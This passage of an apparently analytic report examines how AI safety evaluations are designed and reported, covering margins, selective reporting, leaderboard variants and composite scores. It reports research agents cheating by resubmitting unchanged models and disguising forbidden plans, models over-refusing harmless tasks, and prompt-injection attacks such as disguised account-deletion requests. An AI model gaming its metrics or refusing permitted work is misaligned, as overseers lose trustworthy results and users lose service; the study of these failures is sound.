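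A developer whose model narrowly fails may want to add items and test again. With an ordinary test, each check is another chance to pass by luck, and five evenly spaced checks raise a 5 per cent error rate to about 14 per cent. Balachandran instead uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals wide enough to remain valid however often the evaluator checks and whenever they stop.

### Requiring every benchmark to pass

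A developer may want to claim that an update is not meaningfully worse on any benchmark. The model must then pass a non-inferiority test on every one, and no correction for multiple tests is necessary. Suppose the model really is beyond the margin in honest reporting. It can be approved wrongly only if it passes that particular test, which happens at most 2.5 per cent of the time. Requiring it to pass eleven other tests as well cannot make a wrong approval more likely. Zhang and colleagues show that this holds even if the benchmarks are related. (A correction is still necessary if the developer tests several candidate models and releases any that passes.)

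The drawback of requiring a model to pass every test is that good models often fail. If each of twelve independent tests has 80 per cent power, an acceptable model has only about a 7 per cent chance (0.8¹²) of passing them all. Raising that chance to 80 per cent would require about 98 per cent power on each test, which takes roughly twice as many items. For instruction following, this means about 11,000 items per model instead of 5,300. The chance of passing all twelve is higher than 7 per cent if results on different benchmarks rise and fall together, but it can never exceed the chance of passing the hardest test.

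Zhang and colleagues had this problem when they applied their procedure to small networks that read handwritten digits. They treated each digit as a slice with a tolerance of three points, but had only 35 to 37 test images per digit. Every candidate failed, including those from a second experiment in which further training had raised average accuracy, so the procedure always kept the old model. Their test was cautious and made few assumptions about the data. A less cautious test would need fewer images, but no test could reliably show that a loss was within three points with so few, because three points is only about one image in 36.

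A developer who cannot test thousands of items per benchmark could apply strict margins to the few behaviours where a loss would do most harm, and report the other intervals without marking them as pass or fail. The developer could then no longer claim that nothing got worse, but a good update would be more likely to pass.

### Who should set the margin

Statistics can show whether a model meets a margin, but the choice of margin depends on how much harm a loss does. A two-point loss on the harmless-requests benchmark means two more refusals per hundred requests. A user notices a refusal and can rephrase the question. A two-point loss on honest reporting means the model hides a failure in two more agent tasks per hundred, and the user may not find out until something depends on the work. That is a good reason for a smaller margin on honest reporting, even though its benchmark has the fewest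 items and is least able to support one. In an unpaired comparison, the developer would need about 8,200 agent tasks to establish even a two-point margin there with 80 per cent power.

A developer may therefore be tempted to choose whatever margin the existing benchmark can support. With 200 tasks, the interval for honest reporting would extend down to −9 points even if the score did not change, so the developer would need a margin of more than nine points to pass. If the developer can do no better, it should say that a nine-point loss remains possible, not that such a loss is harmless.

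The developer usually knows most about how people use the model, but it also wants to release the update, so it benefits from a wide margin. The people who would bear the loss have reason to want a narrow one. A regulator or other outside body, or a large customer in its own contract, could set the margins for the behaviours that matter most to it. Whoever sets the margins must do so before seeing the results, because a developer that already knew of a four-point loss could choose a five-point margin to allow it.

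Regulators already accept some changes that were declared in advance. Usama and Qadir cite the EU AI Act, which exempts certain changes from a new assessment if the provider specified them in the original one, and the US Food and Drug Administration, which lets medical device makers submit plans for future modifications. They propose that a developer declare before training which kinds of input an update should affect, and publish a hash of that declaration (a short code that would reveal any later alteration). Developers could commit to margins in the same way.

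Usama and Qadir limit how many of a model's decisions an update may change outside its declared area, whether for better or worse. This catches changes that a margin on the score would allow. One of their medical updates raised accuracy on non-medical questions by 1.1 points, yet 9.9 per cent of the model's answers to those questions changed. Because improvements also count towards the limit, it cannot replace a margin on the score, but the two can be used together.

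Tolerated losses can also add up over successive releases. Ten updates that each lose two points on honest reporting could all be within a two-point margin, but together they would take the score from 70 to 50. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every release with a fixed reference model, or limiting the total loss across all later releases.

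## Which benchmarks, variants and runs get reported

Readers can apply a margin or a significance test only to the results they are given. Four choices determine which results those are and how they look, and each could flatter the fine-tuned model in the running example:

| Choice | How it could flatter the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|
| Which benchmarks enter the suite | The developer never runs the tests of harmless requests and honest reporting |
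| Which results it publishes | It runs all twelve benchmarks and leaves those two out |
| Which variant or run it shows | It trains ten versions, or tests one version ten times, and shows the best result |
| Which aggregation rule it uses | It gives the median change (+1) instead of the mean (−0.83) |

The first two choices produce the same published table, with the nine wins and one loss counted earlier and a mean change of (13 − 1)/10, or +1.2 points. A reader cannot tell from this table whether the developer hid two bad results or never looked for them.

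Selective reporting means publishing only some of the benchmarks, variants or runs that a developer tried, chosen after seeing the results. Leaving a test out of the plan is different, but the distinction can blur in practice. A developer whose earlier models did badly on a test of honest reporting could guess how a new model would do and leave the test out. A result can also go missing by accident, which may distort an average just as much.

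Even a random choice of benchmarks can give a flattering result. Of the 924 ways to choose six of the twelve benchmarks, 210 (23 per cent) give a positive mean change, the ones that leave out both large losses. With only three benchmarks, 55 per cent of the possible choices show a gain. A developer that chooses after seeing the results can always pick a set that shows a gain.

### How the choice of tests changes the winner

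Dehghani and colleagues found that the winner depended on the choice of tasks in other suites besides SuperGLUE, where six different models could come first depending on which four of the eight tasks counted. In Long Range Arena, which compares neural networks designed to process long inputs efficiently, the overall winner came first on none of the five tasks listed separately. They also list four rankings that each leave out one task, and two of these have a different winner. On VTAB, the suite of 19 image tasks, the best of 32 models was not the same in all three categories.

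Many of the models in these comparisons were variants of one another. The top models may have had similar scores, and if so, a small change to the tasks could easily reorder them. But leading AI models often have similar scores too. The top two on HELM Capabilities were only 0.005 apart.

*Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024) uses the term "cherry-picking" for any selection of a few datasets that may not represent the wider field, whether deliberate or random. It finds that such selections can seriously distort how good a forecasting method looks, even when researchers report results on more datasets.

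*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), a paper about a public collection of data sets for classifying time series, gives an extreme example of selective reporting. It proposes a deliberately foolish method that deletes the first quarter of every series and compares the rest in the ordinary way. The method clearly beat the baseline on twenty data sets picked to suit it, but results on the whole archive confirmed that it was a bad idea. The paper points out that an outsider has essentially no way of knowing whether someone chose a subset fairly and before computing any results.

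A standard suite gives researchers less freedom to choose which benchmarks they report, because reviewers will ask about any that are missing. Dehghani and colleagues contrast language research, which has such suites, with research on recommender systems, where researchers can more easily find tests that suit their method. But a standard suite can also favour some models. Seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, which most papers on pretrained language models used, involve relating two or more pieces of text. According to Dehghani and colleagues, this favours transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

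### One set of results, 288 rankings

Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, studied how much the ranking in a real comparison depended on its design. The original study had tested 13 methods for predicting the survival of cancer patients. They took its results and varied four choices:

| Choice | Options |
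|---|---|
| Data sets | All 18, or one of eight subsets with 8 to 10 each |
| Metric | One that assesses the predicted probabilities, or one that assesses only how well a method orders patients by risk |
| Failed runs | Four ways of filling in the missing scores |
| Aggregation rule | Mean, median, mean rank, or the number of data sets on which a method did best |

This gives 9 × 2 × 4 × 4, or 288, combinations. Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one of them, and another four came second. The remaining method, which ignores all information about individual patients, still came as high as third. Ten methods came last or joint last at least once.

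Nießl and colleagues don't think an honest researcher would try all 288 combinations, so they also simulated a researcher who favours a particular method, goes through the four choices in turn and keeps whichever option helps it most. For eight of the 13 methods, this led to the best rank any combination could give. Eleven methods needed at most two changes.

A method that used only ordinary clinical data came first or second in about half of the combinations, so the rankings were not arbitrary. The metric and the data sets usually affected the rankings most, and the aggregation rule affected them less. But the largest shift from any single change came from replacing the mean with the median.

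Researchers sometimes have good reason to change their plans, for example if a metric turns out to give meaningless results. Nießl and colleagues accept such changes if the researchers explain them, and object to changes made to get a hoped-for result. But readers usually can't check when a researcher made each choice.

### The best of many attempts

Suppose a developer makes N equally good attempts, such as training runs that differ only in their random seed, and tests each on a fresh sample of items. Each score equals the same true value plus a random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that even the largest of them is below x standard errors is

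P(largest error < x) = Φ(x)ᴺ,

where Φ(x) is the chance that a single error is below x. With ten attempts, this reaches one half at x = 1.50, because Φ(1.50) is 0.933 and 0.933¹⁰ is 0.5. The best of ten therefore scores at least 1.5 standard errors too high half the time. The average excess is slightly larger. The last column applies it to the honest-reporting benchmark, where the fine-tuned model's standard error is 3.5 points:

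| Attempts | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | In points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.4 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 7.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8.8 |

If the developer trained ten versions that all had a true score of 58 on honest reporting, the highest measured score would be about 63 on average. The apparent loss from the original 70 would then be less than seven points instead of 12, even though all ten versions were equally honest.

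The bias is smaller if all the attempts use the same items, because an easy set of items raises every score. If the scores of any two attempts have correlation ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

If the attempts differ in quality, some of the winner's lead is real. When true quality varies as much as the random errors do, about half of the winner's lead over the average attempt should remain on a retest. The developer can remove the bias by testing the winner on new items and publishing that score, whatever it is.

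A developer can benefit from luck even with only one version of a model. In *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) ran about 100 short everyday tasks on leading models every day in the second half of August 2026. The scores changed enough from day to day that the top three models often swapped places. A developer could run such a test for two weeks and publish the best day's scores.

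### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where users enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It ranks the models by Bradley-Terry strengths calculated from these votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some large developers could test several private variants there and publish only the score of the one they preferred.

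"The Leaderboard Illusion", a study of Chatbot Arena, identified 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard in March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4, and 16 more on the vision leaderboard. It found ten from Google on the main leaderboard between January and March, and none from academic laboratories. The researchers suspect that only certain developers knew they could submit several variants.

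Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, to see how far luck alone could separate their scores. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. The error margins were about 20 points either way, so a gap of this size is unsurprising. If those are 95 per cent margins, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 22 points too high on average. This excess would be smaller if each variant collected more votes.

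They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models ranked between them. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference between the versions. Their simulation of the effect is harder to interpret, because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

Singh and colleagues did not have the scores of other developers' private variants, so they could not measure how much Meta gained. Several of them worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that the Arena showed one of Cohere's models to users less often than rival models.

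Private testing lets developers try out unfinished models without revealing whose they are, a benefit that Singh and colleagues acknowledge. Releasing the variant that users liked best may also give the public a better model. But the votes used to choose a variant overestimate its quality, so its published score should come from votes collected afterwards. The public also needs to know that the released version is the one that was scored, which the Arena did not guarantee.

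### Do models do better on the benchmarks that developers report?

Ho and colleagues looked for signs of gaming in the data behind their ability scores. They classed a benchmark as "optimised-for" if any of eight leading developers had ever published its own model's result on it. To compare benchmarks of similar difficulty, they used only those created in 2024 or later, which gave them nine optimised-for benchmarks and ten others. They estimated each model's ability from each group separately. If developers train for the benchmarks they report, or choose to report those on which their models do well, their models should have higher estimated ability on the optimised-for group.

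The models did look more able on that group, by an average of 0.12 units, but random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences as large. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, depending on which benchmark was used to set the scale, so Ho and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence of optimisation or strategic reporting.

The test was too weak to rule out a substantial effect. A difference of 0.12 units is nearly as large as the 0.14 between o3-high and GPT-5-high. Ho and colleagues equate 0.12 units to a sixth of a year of progress, but it is more than a fifth at the rate of 0.55 units a year that they estimate elsewhere. The average p-value was 0.22, which suggests that only a difference of roughly 0.2 to 0.25 units or more would have been significant. The test could therefore have missed an effect of gaming equal to four months of progress.

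The test could also miss a single developer's omissions, because once one developer has published a result on a benchmark, it treats every model as optimised for that benchmark, including models whose developers left it out. The data include no safety tests, such as those for refusals, so the result can't show whether developers report those selectively. Google DeepMind, one of the eight developers, funded the work and employed two of the five authors.

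Still, if gaming explained most of the progress on published benchmarks, the difference would probably have been much larger. Dehghani and colleagues cite similar evidence from a study of classification contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site. The study found no significant overfitting, even though competitors had used the same test data repeatedly.

### What developers publish about capability and safety

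Developers report some capability benchmarks much more consistently than safety benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists which benchmarks from its sample appeared in eleven commercial model releases between April 2025 and March 2026. Eight releases included the knowledge test MMLU or its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Three included BBQ, a test of social bias, alongside at most one other bias test. One release, Grok 4.1, included the sample's sycophancy test.

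These counts leave out safety tests outside the sample, so they don't show how much safety testing the developers did. But they suggest that a buyer could compare most of these models on general knowledge and few on bias or sycophancy.

Developers may have good reason to leave out some safety benchmarks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major faults in 42 per cent of safety and alignment tasks, compared with 14 per cent of coding tasks and 13 per cent of mathematics tasks. About half of the faults in safety and alignment tasks concerned scoring, for example an unreliable AI judge.

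The true rates may be lower. On three other benchmarks, only 41 to 58 per cent of the agent's findings closely matched entries in lists of known faults, though at least one of those lists was incomplete. Removing faulty tasks can also become a form of selection if a developer chooses them after seeing the results. In this study, removing the flagged tasks raised average performance on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9 per cent.

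For tests of dangerous capabilities, developers may instead prefer a version that shows little progress. A high score on a test of laboratory skills that could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, may oblige a developer to add safeguards or delay a release.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a case where the version of a test affected whether a new model appeared to improve on its predecessor. OpenAI's report on its o3 model included a virology test in a format with one correct answer per question. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59 per cent, so the report showed no progress on this test. The test's creators later published a harder format that asks for every correct answer, on which o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent. The paper doesn't suggest that anyone chose the first format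 for its effect on the comparison, and OpenAI could not have used the harder one because it came out after the report.

Reed and colleagues checked the reports for o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report for at least one test, and another eight were only partly met. No report met the remaining seven, which included giving an example question and stating what result would have changed the developer's conclusion.

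No single report came close to meeting all 16 of the criteria that at least one of them met. The table shows the most criteria that each report met, at least partly, for any one test:

| Report | Criteria met for its best-documented test | Criteria that applied |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 11 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 19 |

Some of the gaps affected how readers would interpret a score. Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other sources, the model did better than the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. (On one test, the experts had answered a harder version.)

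These reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and Reed and colleagues chose them because they were among the most detailed. Applying the checklist required some judgement, and they sent their assessments to the three companies for comment. STREAM mainly covers how well a developer documents the tests in its report, so a developer could meet every criterion for the tests it included and still leave out one with an embarrassing result.

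### Fixing the suite in advance

Before it has any results, a developer can commit to a suite, the metrics, the aggregation rule, the number of runs and the version it will test. The developer in the running example would then have to publish the two large losses or explain why they were missing.

Committing to a test suite in advance does not ensure that the suite is good. The developer could omit a test that its earlier models failed, or have no test for a known risk, as happened at OpenAI with sycophancy. The developer should therefore be free to add tests later, as long as it marks them as additions and still reports everything in the original plan. Outsiders could also propose tests before the developer settles the list.

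### Full tables, including losses

If developers published every result from every benchmark they ran, they couldn't hide losses. Readers could also combine the results in their own way, so the developer's choice of the median or the mean would matter much less. A full table takes little work to produce once the tests are done, and a summary can still come first for readers who want one.

A table of final scores does not show how many versions or runs the developer tried. Readers need at least that number, and preferably all the scores, to allow for the bias from reporting the best of many. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every submitted variant's score permanently and to limit each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time. With three equally good variants, the best score would still be about 0.85 standard errors too high on average, but readers would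 also see the other two.

Some details, such as questions about biological weapons, may be too dangerous to publish, so STREAM accepts confirmation from a third party in place of sensitive material. A developer that withholds a result could likewise list the test and have an outside expert confirm what it showed.

### Held-out tests

A held-out test uses items that the developer has never seen, so the developer cannot train on them. It also gives an unbiased score for a variant chosen by other means. But if the developer submits many variants to the test and keeps the best, that variant's score is biased upward. New questions alone do not prevent this. Chatbot Arena's users write new prompts all the time, but developers could still test many variants there and keep the best score.

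The organisation that runs a held-out test can limit the number of submissions, or use one set of items to choose a variant and another to score it. Splitting the items makes both scores noisier. If the 200 honest-reporting tasks were split into two sets of 100, the standard error of the final score would rise from 3.5 to 4.9 points.

### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can run benchmarks that a developer would prefer to avoid, and check the results it publishes. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite a published MMLU score of 71.8 per cent for Google's Gemini, but an independent study got 65.2. Differences in test software may explain the gap, as they do for LLaMA 65B's two MMLU scores, but the independent result still shows that readers cannot rely on the higher score alone.

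Cost limits how much outsiders can check. According to Cummins-Mburu and colleagues, one group spent $40,000 on a single run of nine models on nine agent benchmarks. A complete run of their own benchmark costs less than $50, so testers can afford to run it daily, which can reveal changes after release. But the benchmark consists of about 100 everyday tasks and cannot replace a suite that tests for specific harms.

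An outside evaluator's published results can also be selective if the developer controls what it publishes. Chatbot Arena was an outside evaluator, but its rules let some developers choose which scores the public saw. An evaluator that tests a model before release therefore needs the developer to agree, before the results are known, that it can publish them without further approval.

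## Judging a safety intervention as a whole

Even with a complete and honest set of results, a developer still has to decide whether a safety intervention made the model better. There are four standards for that decision:

| Standard | Accept the new version if |
|---|---|
| One composite score | A single number that combines all the benchmarks goes up |
| Target and gates | The targeted problem shrinks and the model passes every gate, a pass/fail condition that no gain elsewhere can buy off |
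| Pareto improvement | No benchmark gets worse and at least one gets better |
| Full profile | Someone who has seen every gain and loss judges the change worth making |

The standards differ mainly in how they handle trade-offs. The weights in a composite score set in advance how much gain on one measure offsets a loss on another. Gates allow any loss up to a limit, while requiring a Pareto improvement rules out losses altogether. A full profile leaves the trade-offs to a person who has already seen the results.

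### A model that refuses everything

Under any of these standards, the verdict depends on which benchmarks are included. If a suite contains only harm tests, a model that refuses every request can easily win. It would never explain how to build a weapon, obey an attacker's planted instruction or disclose an address. If the scoring counts a refusal as avoiding the fault, this model would score 100 on six of the benchmarks in the running example: jailbreaks, prompt injection, truthfulness, bias, toxicity and privacy. The untuned model averages 73 on those six. The model that refuses everything would therefore have the best composite score and be a Pareto improvement on every model that scores below 100 on any of the six, even though it is useless.

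A suite therefore has to measure over-refusal, where a model declines harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Ordinary usefulness tests are also necessary, but they don't replace this measurement because questions such as mathematics problems rarely sound dangerous. In the running example, scores for general knowledge and mathematics each rose by a point while refusals of harmless requests doubled.

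Chen and colleagues found that an automated search readily discovers the shortcut of refusing harmless requests along with harmful ones. They had AI agents look for training methods that would raise a small model's score on one jailbreak benchmark, and rejected any method that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On HarmBench, the rejected methods closed 80.1 per cent of the headroom and the accepted ones 28.6 per cent. On another benchmark, StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2 and 43.1 per cent. One rejected model complied with only 6 per cent of harmless requests, well below the 58 per cent required for acceptance.

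One refusal can make an agent fail a whole task. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) cites a study of models trained to resist prompt injection. These models failed at the first step of 47 to 77 per cent of harmless tasks, before reading any outside text that could contain an attack. The model without this training failed at the first step of 3 per cent. Because the software kept retrying refused steps, the share of tasks that ran out of time rose from 13 per cent to as much as 99 per cent.

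The training also left the models vulnerable to attacks that lacked the usual warning signs. One trained model obeyed 78 per cent of requests to delete a user's account when they were presented as a quality check. Li and Zhao argue that developers should enforce an agent's permissions outside the model, and their most striking figures come from a single earlier study, so other defences may have smaller drawbacks.

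### Composites that penalise weakness

A developer who uses a composite score can publish its formula before testing, rank hundreds of candidates with it and accept a small loss in return for a large gain. But gains can also offset losses that nobody would have accepted. Some composites limit this by giving low scores extra weight.

Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, use such a composite to compare methods for making image generators safer. They score each method from 0 to 1 on safety (S), how well the images match the request (P), image quality (Q) and robustness (R). Robustness means how well the safety survives when someone later fine-tunes the model on harmless images. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

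SPQR = 4/(1/S + 1/P + 1/Q + 1/R).

Three of the methods show how it differs from a plain mean:

| Method | S | P | Q | R | Plain mean | SPQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EraseDiff | 0.988 | 0.593 | 0.050 | 0.726 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.894 | 0.953 | 0.780 | 0.159 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| RECE | 0.938 | 0.973 | 0.934 | 0.980 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

EraseDiff makes the model very safe but ruins its pictures, and its high safety score doesn't make up for that in the harmonic mean. AdvUnlearn looks good at first, but much of the safety disappears when someone fine-tunes the model, which a test at release would have missed.

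The low scores are less exact than they look. Alam and colleagues scale quality between the worst and best methods in the comparison, and add a small constant so that the worst method does not get zero. The constant appears to be 0.05, judging by the published figures. With 0.001, the paper's example value, EraseDiff's SPQR would be about 0.004. Adding a worse method to the comparison would also raise the quality scores of most of the others. The robustness formula, as printed, gives 0.5 when later fine-tuning changes nothing. Alam and colleagues advise readers to rely on the ranking rather than the size of the scores.

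In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues used a stricter composite, the geometric mean of headroom closed. It falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so a method can't score well by improving results on only the easy ones. In one sycophancy experiment, the best method closed 41 per cent of the headroom on one benchmark but only 1.5 per cent on another, for an overall score of 6.0 per cent.

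This rule is very sensitive near zero. Suppose a model starts with 100 correct answers out of 200 on each of three benchmarks. A method that raises two of these counts to 150 and leaves the third at 100 scores zero. One more correct answer on the third benchmark raises the overall score to 13.6 per cent, although a single answer could easily be luck.

### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

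The main experiments combined this composite with gates. Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether AI agents could find training methods that reduce known faults in a model's behaviour. They studied ten, which they call alignment failures, and kept back one test of each that the agents never saw:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up the truth to agree with the user | Questions with false assumptions, followed by pushback |
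| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | An unseen family of jailbreaks |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions planted in data or tool output | Attacks on an agent that uses tools |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage it does not need | Unseen text-adventure games |
| Deception | Says what it privately knows to be false when under pressure | New situations that reward deception |
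| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | Checking summaries against their sources |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | Scenes with two people, and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | Cases under the EU's data protection law |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | Games in which points conflict with ethics |
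| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Science questions |

For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier work and a shared leaderboard, then propose a method in writing before seeing any results. It then had about 30 minutes on one processor to train a small model of two to seven billion parameters. The agents could not use benchmark questions or copy answers from a stronger model. A separate program scored each trained model on three to five benchmarks for the failure and rejected any that did much worse on general knowledge (MMLU), grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) or instruction following (IFEval).

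The best score rose over time for all ten failures, though by very different amounts. The best method closed 82 per cent of the headroom for deception and 26 per cent for sycophancy. On the held-out tests, the top method beat the untrained model for every failure. Chen and colleagues had chosen models that clearly showed each failure, so that there was room for improvement, and the same methods might achieve less on a model with milder failures.

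For each failure, they then chose the leading method with the best held-out score for two further checks. The first applied the method to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted. The second used Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model invents situations to provoke the failure and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than untrained models on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. This is the strongest evidence that the methods work, because nobody had used the Petri results to choose them. However, the researcher, the auditor and the judge were all Claude models, and two of the three authors are affiliated with Anthropic.

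Optimising several benchmarks at once was important. When a team of agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9 per cent of the headroom there, but it increased the headroom by 11.9 per cent on a second benchmark and closed only 2.0 per cent on a third.

For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from different parts of the ranking. These are Petri scores, so lower is safer:

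| Method's place in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The composite score separated poor methods from decent ones, but it was little help in telling which of the methods above the median were safer. The method near the bottom for deception had a positive composite score, yet it left the model worse on deception than it had been without training.

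### Comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The human researchers could not test their ideas and revise them. The agents' figure is the best score among roughly 150 methods, and picking the best of many scores biases the result upwards. The composite may also have undervalued some human ideas, because an idea can score zero even if it improves every benchmark except one. For three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the capability gates scored above zero.

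Some agents tried to exploit the same bias. Chen and colleagues excluded 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4 per cent) for cheating. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. Others imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported method.

### What the gates let through

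The case for gates is that they separate whether the intervention fixed its target from whether it broke anything else. But a gate can only detect regressions in what it measures, and only if its benchmark is precise enough to show them.

Chen and colleagues used 300 questions for MMLU and 200 each for GSM8K and IFEval. They applied the lenient overlap rule discussed earlier and estimated that a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count as a failure.

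Instruction-following scores fell with all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of the failures. All ten methods passed the gate, but a direct test of the difference would probably have rejected those five, because it would have needed a drop of only about 8 or 9 points. Mathematics scores fell by 10 points for reward hacking and 5 for social bias, while general knowledge scores held steady or rose for eight of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues say that their methods largely preserve general capability, which is fair for knowledge, but these models became noticeably worse at following instructions.

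An imprecise gate does more harm when an automated search chooses the method. If methods that reduce instruction following tend to score higher on the target, choosing the passing method with the highest target score will favour those that reduce it by as much as the gate allows. A developer who allows a ten-point drop should therefore expect to lose some of those ten points.

The main experiments also had no pass/fail check for the other nine failures. A method that reduced sycophancy could have made the model more deceptive without affecting the method's score or the capability checks. Chen and colleagues recognise this problem and ran further experiments on many failures at once.

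### Ten failures at once

The joint experiments used two larger models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, with twelve agents working on each for a week. A Petri audit of 548 conversations scored every trained model on ten kinds of harm. Some of these, such as deception and sycophancy, matched the original failures, but others, such as self-harm, child safety and emotional reliance, were new. The joint experiments therefore do not show whether each of the original ten fixes harmed the other nine.

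The composite had to change too. Several harms were already rare in the untrained models, and a single one that failed to improve would have reduced the geometric mean to zero. Chen and colleagues therefore took the geometric mean over only the harms that improved and multiplied it by the share that improved:

score = (number improved/10) × geometric mean of headroom closed on those.

This formula ignores the size of any loss, so if results improve on nine harms and worsen on one, the score is the same whether the loss is one point or fifty. A separate gate therefore rejected models with a statistically significant regression on any of the ten harms. Further gates covered over-refusal, incoherent text and signs that the model had detected it was being tested.

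| | GLM-4-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Models scored | 340 | 227 |
| Models that improved on all ten harms | 116 | 141 |
| Models that failed a gate | 73 | 90 |
| Failures that included over-refusal | 69 | 84 |
| Best score that passed every gate | 21.6 | 38.7 |
| Best score that failed a gate | 48.0 | 54.4 |

The agents could often reduce all ten harms together. The regression gate rejected only two models in the first experiment and none in the second. The main trade-off was between safety and willingness to help. The highest-scoring version of GLM-4-32B beat the best passing version on nine of the ten harms, but its over-refusal rating was 1.87 on a scale from 1 to 10, up from 1.01 for the untrained model. Over 548 conversations, that increase equals flatly refusing about 52 harmless requests. Among the rejected versions of the 72B model, 24 had also lost too much ability in grade-school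 mathematics.

The winning version of GLM-4-32B only just passed the over-refusal gate, with a rating of 1.047. The increase in over-refusal was about two and a half standard errors, which would have been significant in a direct test. But it is equivalent to only about two outright refusals in 548 conversations, so it would probably have fallen within a sensible margin. The harm-reduction scores come from the same kind of audit that the agents were optimising, so they are weaker evidence than the Petri results in the main experiments.

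A third joint experiment tested the approach on a much stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving it, again with gates for regressions and over-refusal. The best attempt used about 2,400 training examples and scored 65 per cent on the audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full safety training.

### Pareto improvement

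A developer who can claim a Pareto improvement doesn't need to justify how the scores are weighted, because none of them got worse. Li and Zhao apply a similar standard to agents. They want separate scores for completing the task, staying within the user's permissions and resisting attackers, and they don't count a method as an improvement if it raises one score by lowering another.

The standard, taken literally, is nearly impossible to meet with noisy scores. If a change had no effect, the chance that none of twelve independent benchmark scores would fall is about 1 in 4,096. Even if the change truly raised every benchmark by one standard error, all twelve would show a gain only about one time in eight. A workable version must allow losses within a margin, which makes it a set of non-inferiority gates covering every benchmark.

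The standard is also easier to meet when fewer things are measured. The winning version of GLM-4-32B was a Pareto improvement on the ten harms, but not when over-refusal was added as an eleventh measure. The standard can also be too strict. Most people would accept one extra refusal per thousand requests if a model stopped helping with half of the attacks that had worked on it, but this would not be a Pareto improvement.

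### Leaving the full profile to judgement

The alternative is to publish all the results and let people weigh them. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, recommends reporting capability, the robustness of a model's behaviour and the developer's disclosures as separate kinds of evidence instead of combining them into one safety score. A hospital and a game studio may then both be right to reach different verdicts on the same model.

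A profile can also include evidence that no benchmark provides. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who develop safety benchmarks. Those in industry said they relied on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), user logs and user feedback to evaluate their companies' systems, rather than published benchmarks. Five interviews are too few to show how common this is.

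Judgement can be swayed by the result someone wants. One of the interviewees complained that a good or bad safety score has no clear consequences, except that a company can say its product is fine. OpenAI released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts. If nobody has said beforehand which losses would be unacceptable, almost any loss can seem tolerable once a launch date is near.

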